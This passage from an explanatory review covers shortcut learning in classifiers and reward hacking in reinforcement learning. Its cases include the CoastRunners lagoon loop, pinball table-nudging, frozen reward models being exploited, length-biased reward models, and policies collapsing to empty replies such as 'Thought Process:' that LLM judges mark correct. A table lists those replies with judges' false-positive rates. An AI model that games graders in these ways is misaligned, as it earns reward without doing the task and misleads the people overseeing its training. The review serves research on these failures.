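For the true feature, y · x is always 1. For the artifact, it is 5 on the examples where the artifact agrees with the label and −5 where it disagrees, which averages 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 5 = 4.5. After one step, w₁ is 0.5η and w₂ is 2.25η, so the artifact's weight has moved 4.5 times as far. Because the classifier multiplies that weight by a feature of size 5, the artifact adds or subtracts 11.25η from the score, while the true feature adds or subtracts only 0.5η, a ratio of 22.5.

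The classifier is right when the artifact agrees with the label, because both features then push the score the right way. It gets every other example wrong, because the artifact easily outweighs the true feature. Its accuracy is 95%, although a perfect rule was available in the same data.

### The first update as a vote

The calculation works like a vote among the training examples. Each example where the cue agrees with the label pushes the cue's weight up, and each example where it disagrees pushes the weight down by the same amount. If the cue has size B and agrees with the label in a share p of the examples, the average push is pB − (1 − p)B = (2p − 1)B. The size changes how far the weight moves, but the direction depends only on whether p is above one half. So the classifier learns the cue if more examples agree with it than disagree. (If most disagree, the weight becomes negative and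 the classifier uses the cue in reverse.)

The formula comes from *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020), which identifies this early update as the point where gradient descent picks up the accidental correlation. The threshold is one half in supervised training, but in reinforcement learning it is the policy's pass rate, at least in the simplified analysis by Li and colleagues.

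A cue can win the vote and still have less influence than the true feature. After the first step, its influence relative to a true feature of size 1 is (2p − 1)B², which gives these results:

| Size of artifact | Agreement with label | Influence relative to true feature | Accuracy after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.9 | 100% |
| 2 | 95% | 3.6 | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 22.5 | 95% |
| 5 | 55% | 2.5 | 55% |
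| 5 | 51% | 0.5 | 100% |

In the fourth row, a cue that is barely better than chance overrides a perfect one because it is five times as large.

### Why the artifact's weight shrinks so slowly

If training continues, the classifier corrects itself. The factor (1 − q) is large for examples it gets badly wrong, so the misleading examples soon count for more in each update. They make up 5% of the data, so the artifact's weight stops growing when each of them counts 19 times as much as each of the other examples. The true feature's weight keeps rising because every example supports it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the classifier takes well over 200 steps to get the misleading examples right.

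Even then, the artifact's contribution to the score levels off at about 1.5 instead of disappearing, while the true feature's contribution grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. After 1,000 steps, the classifier would still mislabel an example with a misleading artifact three times the usual size. Nagarajan and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear classifiers, the artifact's share of the score shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and shrinks more slowly the more often the artifact agrees with the label.

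They also tested whether the number of examples supporting the shortcut matters in neural networks. They made two copies of each image in a set, one with an artifact that agreed with the label and one with an artifact that disagreed. Then they duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplication added no new distinct images, but networks trained on the unequal dataset did worse than those trained on the equal one when the artifact changed at test time. The result held for a simple network on handwritten digits and a deeper one on photographs, so the effect is not limited to logistic regression.

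### Updates that add up

The same arithmetic may help explain why networks learn general rules at all. A large network can fit random labels perfectly, so it could memorise real ones too, yet it usually does well on new data. *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) suggests that this is because similar examples have similar gradients. Their updates add up, so training favours changes that help many examples at once.

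Suppose one of 100 training examples has a smudge of size 5 that appears in no other. The smudge's average push is 5/100 = 0.05, while the artifact's is 4.5, or 90 times as much, so gradient descent will learn the artifact long before it memorises the smudge. This protects well against overfitting but not against shortcuts, because an artifact that appears in most of the examples gets the same advantage as a real regularity.

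*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) extends the theory, arguing that coherent gradients lead to stable models, which depend little on any single training example and therefore generalise well. But an X-ray network that recognises the hospital is also stable, since removing one patient would hardly change it. The theory concerns new data from the same source. These papers did not test it on artifacts, so extending it to them is an inference from the arithmetic. The experimental support is also mixed. According to *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022), a follow-up by Chatterjee and Zielinski found more evidence that aligned gradients accompany good generalisation, but called the connection "complicated".

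### Gradient starvation

The factor (1 − q) also means that once the artifact has made the classifier confident about most examples, those examples produce very small updates for every feature, including the true one. In the two-feature task, the true feature's weight soon grows at about a fifth of its initial speed. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) found that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones and named this gradient starvation.

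*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. A feature's strength measures how prominent it is in the network's initial representation of the data. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that starvation happens when two features differ in strength and the training examples couple them. The proof assumes an extremely wide network whose output is nearly linear in its parameters.

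An example with points in a plane illustrates the effect. When a straight line could not separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When the points were shifted very slightly so that the horizontal coordinate alone could separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical coordinate and put its boundary very close to the points. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies for overfitting helped.

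Their test on real photographs used CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, with hair colour as the label. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. A standard network's accuracy was 94.61% on average but 40.35% on blond men. Adding a penalty on large output scores, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that examples stop contributing to training, raised accuracy on blond men to 83.24%. This supports the proposed mechanism, though the researchers tuned four settings of the penalty for this task.

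In another of their experiments, a network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a colour added that usually matched the label. A standard network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on a test set where the colour usually pointed the wrong way. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the shape of the digit could predict at most 75% of them, whereas the colour matched 80% or 90%, depending on the part of the training set. Colour was the better cue in the training data, so using it was not a mistake by that standard. Starvation explains only why the network did not also learn the shapes. With the penalty, the network still learned the colour, but it also learned enough about shape to score 68.4% on the reversed test.

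Pezeshki and colleagues compare shortcut learning to learning chess from a book that marks each best move with a red arrow. A network that learns to follow the arrows gets every move in the book right, so nothing pushes it to learn chess.

### Simplicity bias

In the two-feature task, the true feature was as simple as the artifact but smaller. Shortcuts in real data are often simpler than the intended rule, and Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this difference in simplicity on its own in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, and four if the labels alternate across five bands.

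To find out which features a trained network used, researchers shuffled one feature's values among the test examples so that it no longer predicted the label. Accuracy falls to 50% if the network depends entirely on that feature and does not change if the network ignores it. In one experiment, a single simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 249 others had no effect. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks learned the complex ones perfectly from the same number of examples, so neither dataset size nor network capacity explains the result.

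The bias persisted when the simple feature was a worse predictor than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature uninformative in 10% of the examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%, and added seven-band features that predicted the label perfectly. After a search over learning rates and other settings, six networks of different sizes relied only on the simple feature and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data. Logistic regression scores about the same after one step in the two-feature task, but these networks had finished training.

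The researchers repeated the test with images. Each one had a handwritten 0 or 1 stacked on a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half could be used to predict the label. Four standard image networks used only the digit. One of them got 95.4% right when trained on the photographs alone, so it was able to learn to tell cars from trucks.

Simplicity bias may also explain why the triggers that Wallace and colleagues found for one text classifier worked on others. Shah and colleagues looked for a single small change that would make a network misclassify almost any input. On their main synthetic dataset, 99.6% of the change fell on the one simple feature, and networks of three different designs had nearly the same weak spot. If different networks all rely on the simplest cue, an attack on that cue should transfer between them.

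Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer learns the simple feature and almost nothing of the complex one. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier experiments relied on partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature, and they provide a rigorous one for such networks. Simple features are harder to identify in an ordinary photograph, where counting boundary pieces doesn't clearly show whether grass is simpler than a cow.

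### Predictive features and available ones

The features a network comes to rely on are partly predictable before training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) fed images of shapes in various colours and textures to networks with random weights, then tested how well a linear classifier could recover each property from the networks' internal activity. Colour was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. When they trained networks on data where two of these properties predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as before training. Training sometimes made the less favoured property harder to recover than it had been in the untrained network, even though it also predicted the label perfectly.

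In a second experiment, the inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one, which requires a nonlinear calculation. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time throughout the experiment. The network used the hard feature when the easy one was a poor predictor, so it was capable of learning the hard one. But it used the easy feature instead even when that agreed with the label only 80% of the time. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) extends this line of work to tasks about the relations between objects, and finds that the order of learning and the position of a feature also bias a network's representations.

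In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it), which such experiments can easily confuse. In their synthetic data, every example has a core feature that predicts the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that is no more predictive. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor than the core feature before mixing both into the input.

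A good classifier should use a correlated shortcut to some extent, so the study measured only how much more a network relied on it than the statistically best classifier did. When two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear models.

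This last finding limits what the two-feature task can show. Logistic regression is linear, so its bias towards the large artifact occurs mainly early in training, and longer training mostly removes it. In a nonlinear network the bias can remain. Hermann and colleagues prove, using several approximations, that very wide two-layer networks differ in this way. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features however available they are. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is its availability and μ increases with its predictivity, so it can be more sensitive to the less predictive feature if that feature is sufficiently more available.

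In images, a feature's availability can depend on its size. When the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the label, a standard image network relied more on the colour of whichever shape covered more pixels, even if that colour was less reliable. The researchers then trained networks to classify birds photographed against different backgrounds. When the background indicated the wrong label, the networks did better if the bird was larger, part of the background was missing, or the background had no colour. This fits the improvement Beery and colleagues found after cropping their camera-trap images, although cropping also makes the animal larger.

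### Easy tasks and large models

Nagarajan and colleagues were dissatisfied with most of these explanations. Some assume that the true feature predicts the label imperfectly, so the classifier needs information from the artifact. Others assume that the true feature is harder to learn than the artifact. The researchers showed that classifiers also fail when neither assumption holds, using tasks in which the true features predict the label perfectly through a linear rule and the artifact is less reliable.

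Besides the slow decay of the artifact's weight, the researchers found a second cause, which affects even a linear classifier that has finished training. Such a classifier tends towards the solution with the smallest weights that still separates all the examples by a fixed margin. In real images, a larger training set needs larger weights, which the researchers suspect is because it includes more of the rare, difficult examples. Using the true features to separate only the few examples where the artifact misleads therefore takes smaller weights than using them to separate the whole set. The classifier can keep its weights small by using the artifact for the majority and the true features for the rest.

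They turn this into bounds on the artifact's weight. Let r be the size of the weights needed for the misleading examples alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the artifact has size 1, its weight is at least 1 − 2√r and at most 1/r − 1. With r = 0.01 the weight is at least 0.8, enough to flip many predictions when the artifact reverses. With r = 0.9 it is at most 0.11. In the two-feature task all examples are equally hard, so the two sizes are equal and a fully trained linear classifier ends up ignoring the artifact.

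Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that enlarging a model well beyond the size needed to fit every training example improved its average accuracy on new data but could make it worse on minority groups, the examples where the artifact misleads. They argue that models tend towards solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. Suppose the artifact is right in 95 cases out of 100 and the true feature, measured noisily, in 90. A model has to memorise five exceptions if it uses the artifact and ten if it uses the true feature, so it tends to use the artifact. Memorising the five exceptions gives the model a perfect training score but does not help it on new examples of the same kind. The effect depended on the proportions of the groups and on how noisy a signal the artifact was.

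Sagawa and colleagues' argument and the geometric argument both depend on how many exceptions the training data contains. In their experiments, throwing away some of the majority examples worked better than giving extra weight to the minority examples.

### Reward models that ignore the picture

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found the same preference for easy features in reward models that score answers to questions about an image. They trained one model on each of three datasets of answer pairs. On average, the models chose the preferred answer 91.4% of the time on new pairs from the dataset they were trained on, but 68.1% of the time on pairs from the other two datasets.

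Much of the same-source accuracy did not require the image, since models that never saw one, in training or in testing, scored only 1.2 points lower. A partial-input baseline like this cannot show whether the full models used the text cues, so the researchers split each set of pairs from other sources by whether the text-only model got them right. The full models scored 39.5 points lower on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Some of those pairs may be harder, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the full models relied heavily on the text.

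The artifact is easy to identify in one dataset, whose makers produced the rejected answers by inserting false details into good ones. Descriptions irrelevant to the question therefore became a sign of a bad answer. The model trained on this dataset scored 100% on new pairs from the same source but 47.8% on one of the other datasets, slightly worse than guessing.

The researchers attribute the problem partly to the data and partly to availability, since fine detail in an image is harder to extract than a pattern in the text. To test this, they varied the number of patches into which the model divides each image. As the explanation predicts, the number of patches was related to how well the models did on other datasets, but adding patches did not help in every case, and the gains levelled off.

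## 2016 to 2024: shortcuts and reward exploits in reinforcement learning

Unlike reward models, which learn from labels, policies learn from rewards, and they can fail in two ways that researchers sometimes call shortcuts. A policy may depend on an accidental cue in its observations even though the reward is correct, in which case it starts to lose reward when the cue becomes misleading. The reward itself may also be wrong, so that training pushes the policy towards behaviour that earns reward without doing the task. The policy can then keep collecting that reward for as long as the grader stays the same.

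### CoinRun: a correct reward and a misleading cue

The best-known case of a misleading cue under a correct reward comes from the video game CoinRun. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. A program keeps generating new levels, so memorising a sequence of moves doesn't work. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

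The reward was correct throughout. The problem was in the training levels, where "move right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward, much as location and shape gave the same labels in the stars and moons task of Geirhos and colleagues. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization, because the agent could still jump and dodge but used these skills to go to the wrong place. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible in the new conditions.

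They also measured this contrast by comparing how probable an agent's path would be under a goal-seeking policy and under an unoptimised one. In a small grid world, a policy that went reliably to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-seeking, compared with 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation requires a list of all the goals the agent might have, so it quickly becomes impractical outside toy environments.

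Scores alone can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the random-coin levels, 3.63 points more than a crude policy that cycled through three rightward moves (55.50%). The crude policy serves as a partial-input baseline because its moves don't depend on where the coin is. Armstrong and colleagues think the 3.63 points may come from avoiding monsters and holes, and they show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Their paper promotes their company's own remedy, which gave them a reason to make the standard agent look bad, but the agent's behaviour matches the earlier result.

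Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an actor to choose moves and a critic to estimate how much reward will follow from the current position. On 950 images from different stages of a level, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it all 114 times it got there. A single training run had therefore produced two different shortcuts, "reach the wall" in the critic and "move right" in the actor.

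In a related maze experiment, the agent learned to go to a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it favoured colour over shape, as Hermann and Lampinen's image networks did. In another maze game, the agent needed keys to open chests and got a reward only for the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it could use only half of them. During training, keys had been scarce and every one had led to a reward.

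Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it much more often, and randomizing more levels improved it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over only the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In one maze, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the goal over quite a large region before the agent stopped using the goal's position.

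The 2% result looks surprising because the classifiers of Shah and colleagues kept relying on a simple feature that was uninformative in 10% of the examples. The results may differ because a coin is easy for a network to detect, while the better feature in Shah and colleagues' task was hard to use. Nobody has tested this comparison directly, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

### Needless searches triggered by a tag in the prompt

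The same fault occurs in language models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, to answer questions using a web search tool and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from Python. The reward was 1 if the final answer was right and 0 otherwise. In each run, the researchers added an irrelevant cue to every question of one kind. One cue was a made-up label, "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]", and another was an instruction to put the final answer between tags.

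They then tested the model on mathematics problems with and without the cue. After training with the web-index label on the factual questions, the model made search calls on 40.1% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the label was present and on 0.9% when it was absent. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so checking only the final answers would hardly have revealed the change.

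Because the researchers could choose how often the cue went with factual questions, they could also measure how reliable it has to be. They did this for the answer-tag instruction:

| Share of cue-bearing prompts where search was the right tool | Search calls on DeepMath problems, with cue and without | Search calls on GSM8K problems, with cue and without |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.4% and 1.7% | 9.5% and 0.0% |
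| 90% | 13.4% and 1.3% | 9.7% and 0.7% |
| 80% | 13.5% and 1.8% | 8.7% and 0.3% |
| 70% | 0.6% and 0.6% | 0.1% and 0.1% |
| 60% | 1.5% and 0.1% | 0.0% and 0.0% |
| 50% | 3.3% and 1.2% | 0.7% and 0.0% |

The effect is large at 80% and more or less gone at 70%, so the threshold seems higher here than the 50% that Nagarajan and colleagues derived for a simple classifier. But the table covers only one cue, with one training run of only 30 steps per row. The 50% row shows a bigger effect than the 70% row, so differences of two points are probably noise, and another run might put the drop somewhere else. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold holds for other cues and longer training.

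Cues that suggested Python, such as a notebook header placed before the mathematics problems, produced almost no needless Python calls on the factual questions. The researchers attribute this to the model's lack of skill with Python. Accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, but accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed between 45% and 50%, so the model never learned a useful Python habit that the cue could trigger. Langosco and colleagues had similarly listed robust skills as a precondition for goal misgeneralization. Yang and colleagues trained with GRPO, which would not have reinforced unhelpful Python calls, with or without a cue.

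The evidence for competence is limited because it comes from only one tool that the model learned to use well and one that it did not. When the researchers swapped the cues, Python-themed cues on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. A cue therefore also seems to need some existing association with the tool, presumably from the model's earlier training.

This is almost the same fault as in supervised learning, since the artifact is in the fixed set of prompts, not in the grader. The one complication is that the reward depends only on the answer. A model that searches needlessly, ignores the result and answers correctly gets full reward, whereas a classifier that follows a misleading cue gets the label wrong and incurs a higher loss. If the designers regard a needless search as a fault, the reward is incomplete, and the case falls between supervised shortcuts and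 cases where the reward itself is wrong.

### The boat race and the pinball table

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the standard example of a wrong reward in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish. OpenAI had included it in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

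DeepMind (2020) explains this as a problem with reward shaping, which gives an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping is safe if the agent gains points for moving closer to the finish and loses the same number for moving away, because a boat that circles then earns nothing overall. Researchers call such rewards potential-based. The target rewards were not potential-based, since each lap of the lagoon added points, so the best policy for the score was no longer the best policy for the race.

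The boat's fault is obvious to anyone who watches it on its training course, whereas the CoinRun agent looks flawless until someone moves the coin. No cue misled the boat agent about how to score, because circling the lagoon did score more than finishing the race.

Lapuschkin and colleagues reported both faults in one paper, in the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag and in a neural network that learned to play the Atari game Pinball. The network first moved the ball into a scoring switch four times, which activated a multiplier. It then repeatedly nudged the virtual table to pass the ball back and forth over the switch, and could score this way indefinitely. It never used the flippers. The researchers noticed because, after long training, their heatmaps no longer highlighted the flippers and concentrated on a few pixels around the switches.

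"Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn" groups both cases under "Clever Hans" behaviour, but the classifier no longer recognises a horse when the tag is removed, while the pinball score is exactly what the game awards. A real pinball table would tilt after a few strong nudges and end the turn. The network had found the limit that the software uses to detect tilting and stayed below it, so its strategy would fail if the programmers lowered that limit. The strategy resembles a shortcut because it works in the training environment but not on the real table that the game imitates.

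Whether an unexpected strategy counts as an exploit depends on human judgement. The same paper describes a network that learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall in Breakout, another Atari game, a trick that human players also use. Lapuschkin and colleagues present this as strategic behaviour, but reward maximisation led to both the tunnel and the nudging, and the reward does not distinguish between them.

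Each of these agents played a single game, so universality is hardly at issue. The lagoon exploit earns reward on every run because every run takes place on the same course. The equivalent for a language model would be a behaviour that earns reward on thousands of different prompts.

### Frozen and updated reward models

A programmer had written the score in these games. When the reward comes from a learned model instead, one remedy for exploits is to keep correcting the model as the policy changes. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) measured what happens without this correction in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games without access to the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a neural network learned to predict a reward that agreed with those comparisons. The full schedule used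 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them before the main training and the rest spread over it. New clips came from the current agent, so the reward model kept learning from the agent's latest behavior.

The researchers froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, although a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose steeply during training while the real game score collapsed.

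Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When they kept updating it, an exploit that became common in the agent's play soon appeared in the clips, the annotator marked it as bad, and the model stopped rewarding it. The score sometimes dropped temporarily. A frozen model is not corrected when a new agent reaches situations that the earlier clips do not cover, and neither is a test suite or answer key that stays the same during training.

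Updating a reward model can remove only the errors that its annotator recognises, so the result depends on who compares the clips. In most of the experiments the annotator was a program with access to the real game score, so it never rated an exploit as good play. Human annotators did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. They tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and the resulting rewards trapped it in unproductive, repetitive behaviour.

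### Longer answers

Language models trained on human preferences bring the two faults together, because the policy exploits the shortcuts of a learned reward model. Developers fit that model, r, to the labelled pairs of responses by minimising

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability. As Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, point out, this is equivalent to binary classification. It is the same loss as in the two-feature task, except that each feature is now a difference between two responses. Length therefore gains weight if the preferred response is longer in more than half of the pairs. Wang and colleagues add that collecting more comparisons does not help, because annotators who favour long or flattering responses will go on doing so.

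Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of a policy's improvement comes from longer responses. They used three preference datasets: WebGPT, with human judgements of answers to general questions; Stack, with votes on answers to technical questions; and RLCD, with automatically generated preferences in conversations. In all three, the longer response was preferred slightly more often than the shorter one. The reward models they trained were much more sensitive to length, with correlations between response length and score of 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

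They then trained policies against these reward models and grouped the outputs by length into 20-token bands, to compare outputs of similar length from before and after training. Any gain in reward within a band must come from something other than length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 and 230 | 203 and 257 | 59 and 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
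| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. The figure for Stack is higher, probably because its answers were already close to the length limit.

The last row comes from an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with a reward based only on how close the output came to a target length, 156 tokens in the case of WebGPT. Any text of 156 tokens would have earned the maximum reward on any question, so every bad answer of that length was a universal false positive. The policies nevertheless did about as well as those trained with the learned reward models.

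The simulated annotators that decided the win rates are language models and may also favour long answers, but such a bias cannot fully explain the results. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer answers than training on the length-only reward did, but won only 48% and 52% of the comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest the difference comes from the penalty in the training objective for moving too far from the starting model. Repetitive filler would be very unlikely under that model, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by writing more of the kind of text it already produced. When they removed the penalty, the win rate of the length-only policies fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

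Length can be a legitimate sign of quality, as the researchers acknowledge, since longer answers often contain more information. Their strongest evidence that the reward models had learned little besides length comes from WebGPT. The reward model there picked the preferred response 61.5% of the time, but only 52.6% when trained on pairs balanced by length, barely better than guessing.

### When more reward makes the answers worse

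Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already measured how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before its answers get worse. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" models on most of these. They then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which at first rose along with the proxy score and later fell, an effect called overoptimization.

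They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

- R(d) = d(α − βd) when they sampled n responses and kept the one that the proxy scored highest;
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) when they used reinforcement learning.

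α describes how fast the score rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 responses. It returns to zero at d = 4, a divergence of 16, or the best of about 24 million. The researchers chose the formula using data with up to 1,000 responses, and it also predicted the results with 60,000. The second curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain, so the two methods cannot be compared by distance alone.

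Larger proxies and more training pairs gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, the proxies were little better than chance. A larger policy did not overoptimize more than a smaller one, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance. Penalizing distance did no more than stopping earlier would, although the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings. It seems to conflict with the benefit that Singhal and colleagues saw from a similar penalty, but their reward was length alone, not a learned model, and the judges were different.

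Gao and colleagues rule out random error in the proxy, the simplest explanation for the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise that is bounded or normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to how much each varies. If both vary equally, the gold score rises by about half as much as the proxy score. The gold score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Since it did fall, the proxy must have had either a different kind of noise or errors that the policy could seek out.

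The gold score came from another trained reward model, not from human judgement. The gold model probably had biases of its own, which the proxies could learn and this experiment could not detect. If it scored longer answers higher than people would, for example, a policy that exploited this bias would have seemed to improve.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Quality, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the outputs, again rose and then fell, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted it with half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more on length, and correcting for length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse. A policy can therefore learn a shortcut directly from the preference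 data, even without a flawed grader. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but gave no explicit law for its effect. It argues that researchers have usually taken the proxy as given, without asking how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data.

### One answer for every question

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2024 that constant answers, which do not depend on the question, can score well with automatic judges, the language models that developers use to compare other models' outputs. In the terms used for graders, such an answer is a false positive with high universality. A longer answer may score better on most prompts, but its text still changes from prompt to prompt.

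The researchers devised these answers themselves, as Wallace and colleagues did with their triggers. Ordinary use would not have exposed the judges' weakness, because models that try to answer the question do not normally produce the same text every time. A policy in training could reach such an answer on its own, but only if it sometimes produces something close enough to earn a reward.

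## 2025: outputs and actions that are rewarded on every prompt

Researchers found the constant answers that fooled automatic judges in 2024 by searching for them. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues reported that a policy had reached much the same kind of answer during ordinary training. They used REINFORCE to train Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from the WebInstructSub dataset, and the policy wrote four responses to each question. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, saw the question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and replied YES or NO.

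Partway through training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy moved sharply away from its starting point, despite a penalty for doing so in the training objective. The researchers then tested the trained model on 5,000 held-out questions from the same source. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3.00% with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." Eleven similar openers made up most of the rest. The judge marked about 90% of these replies as correct. Zhao and colleagues also give "Solution" as an example of the run's output, but it does not appear in their tally of the finished model's replies.

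This was one run, and the paper contrasts it with another that did not collapse, so a judge with this weakness does not always ruin training. Gupta and Joshi report a clearer example, in which ten runs used a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts on problems from MATH, a set of school competition problems. Five of the ten collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs, which took over within about 170 steps.

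### Ten empty replies

After the collapse, Zhao and colleagues tested how many other judges had the same weakness. They used ten replies that contain no answer: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each as the response to about 18,000 questions from five test sets. GSM8K, MATH and AIME contain mathematics problems, with AIME's drawn from a hard American contest, while Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning contain more general questions.

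The table gives each judge's false-positive rate averaged over all ten replies and five test sets, then its worst single result. Omni-Judge and General-Verifier are models trained to check answers, and the rest are general-purpose language models.

| Judge | Average rate | Worst rate | Reply and test set for the worst rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | blank space, AIME |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | blank space, AIME |
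| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
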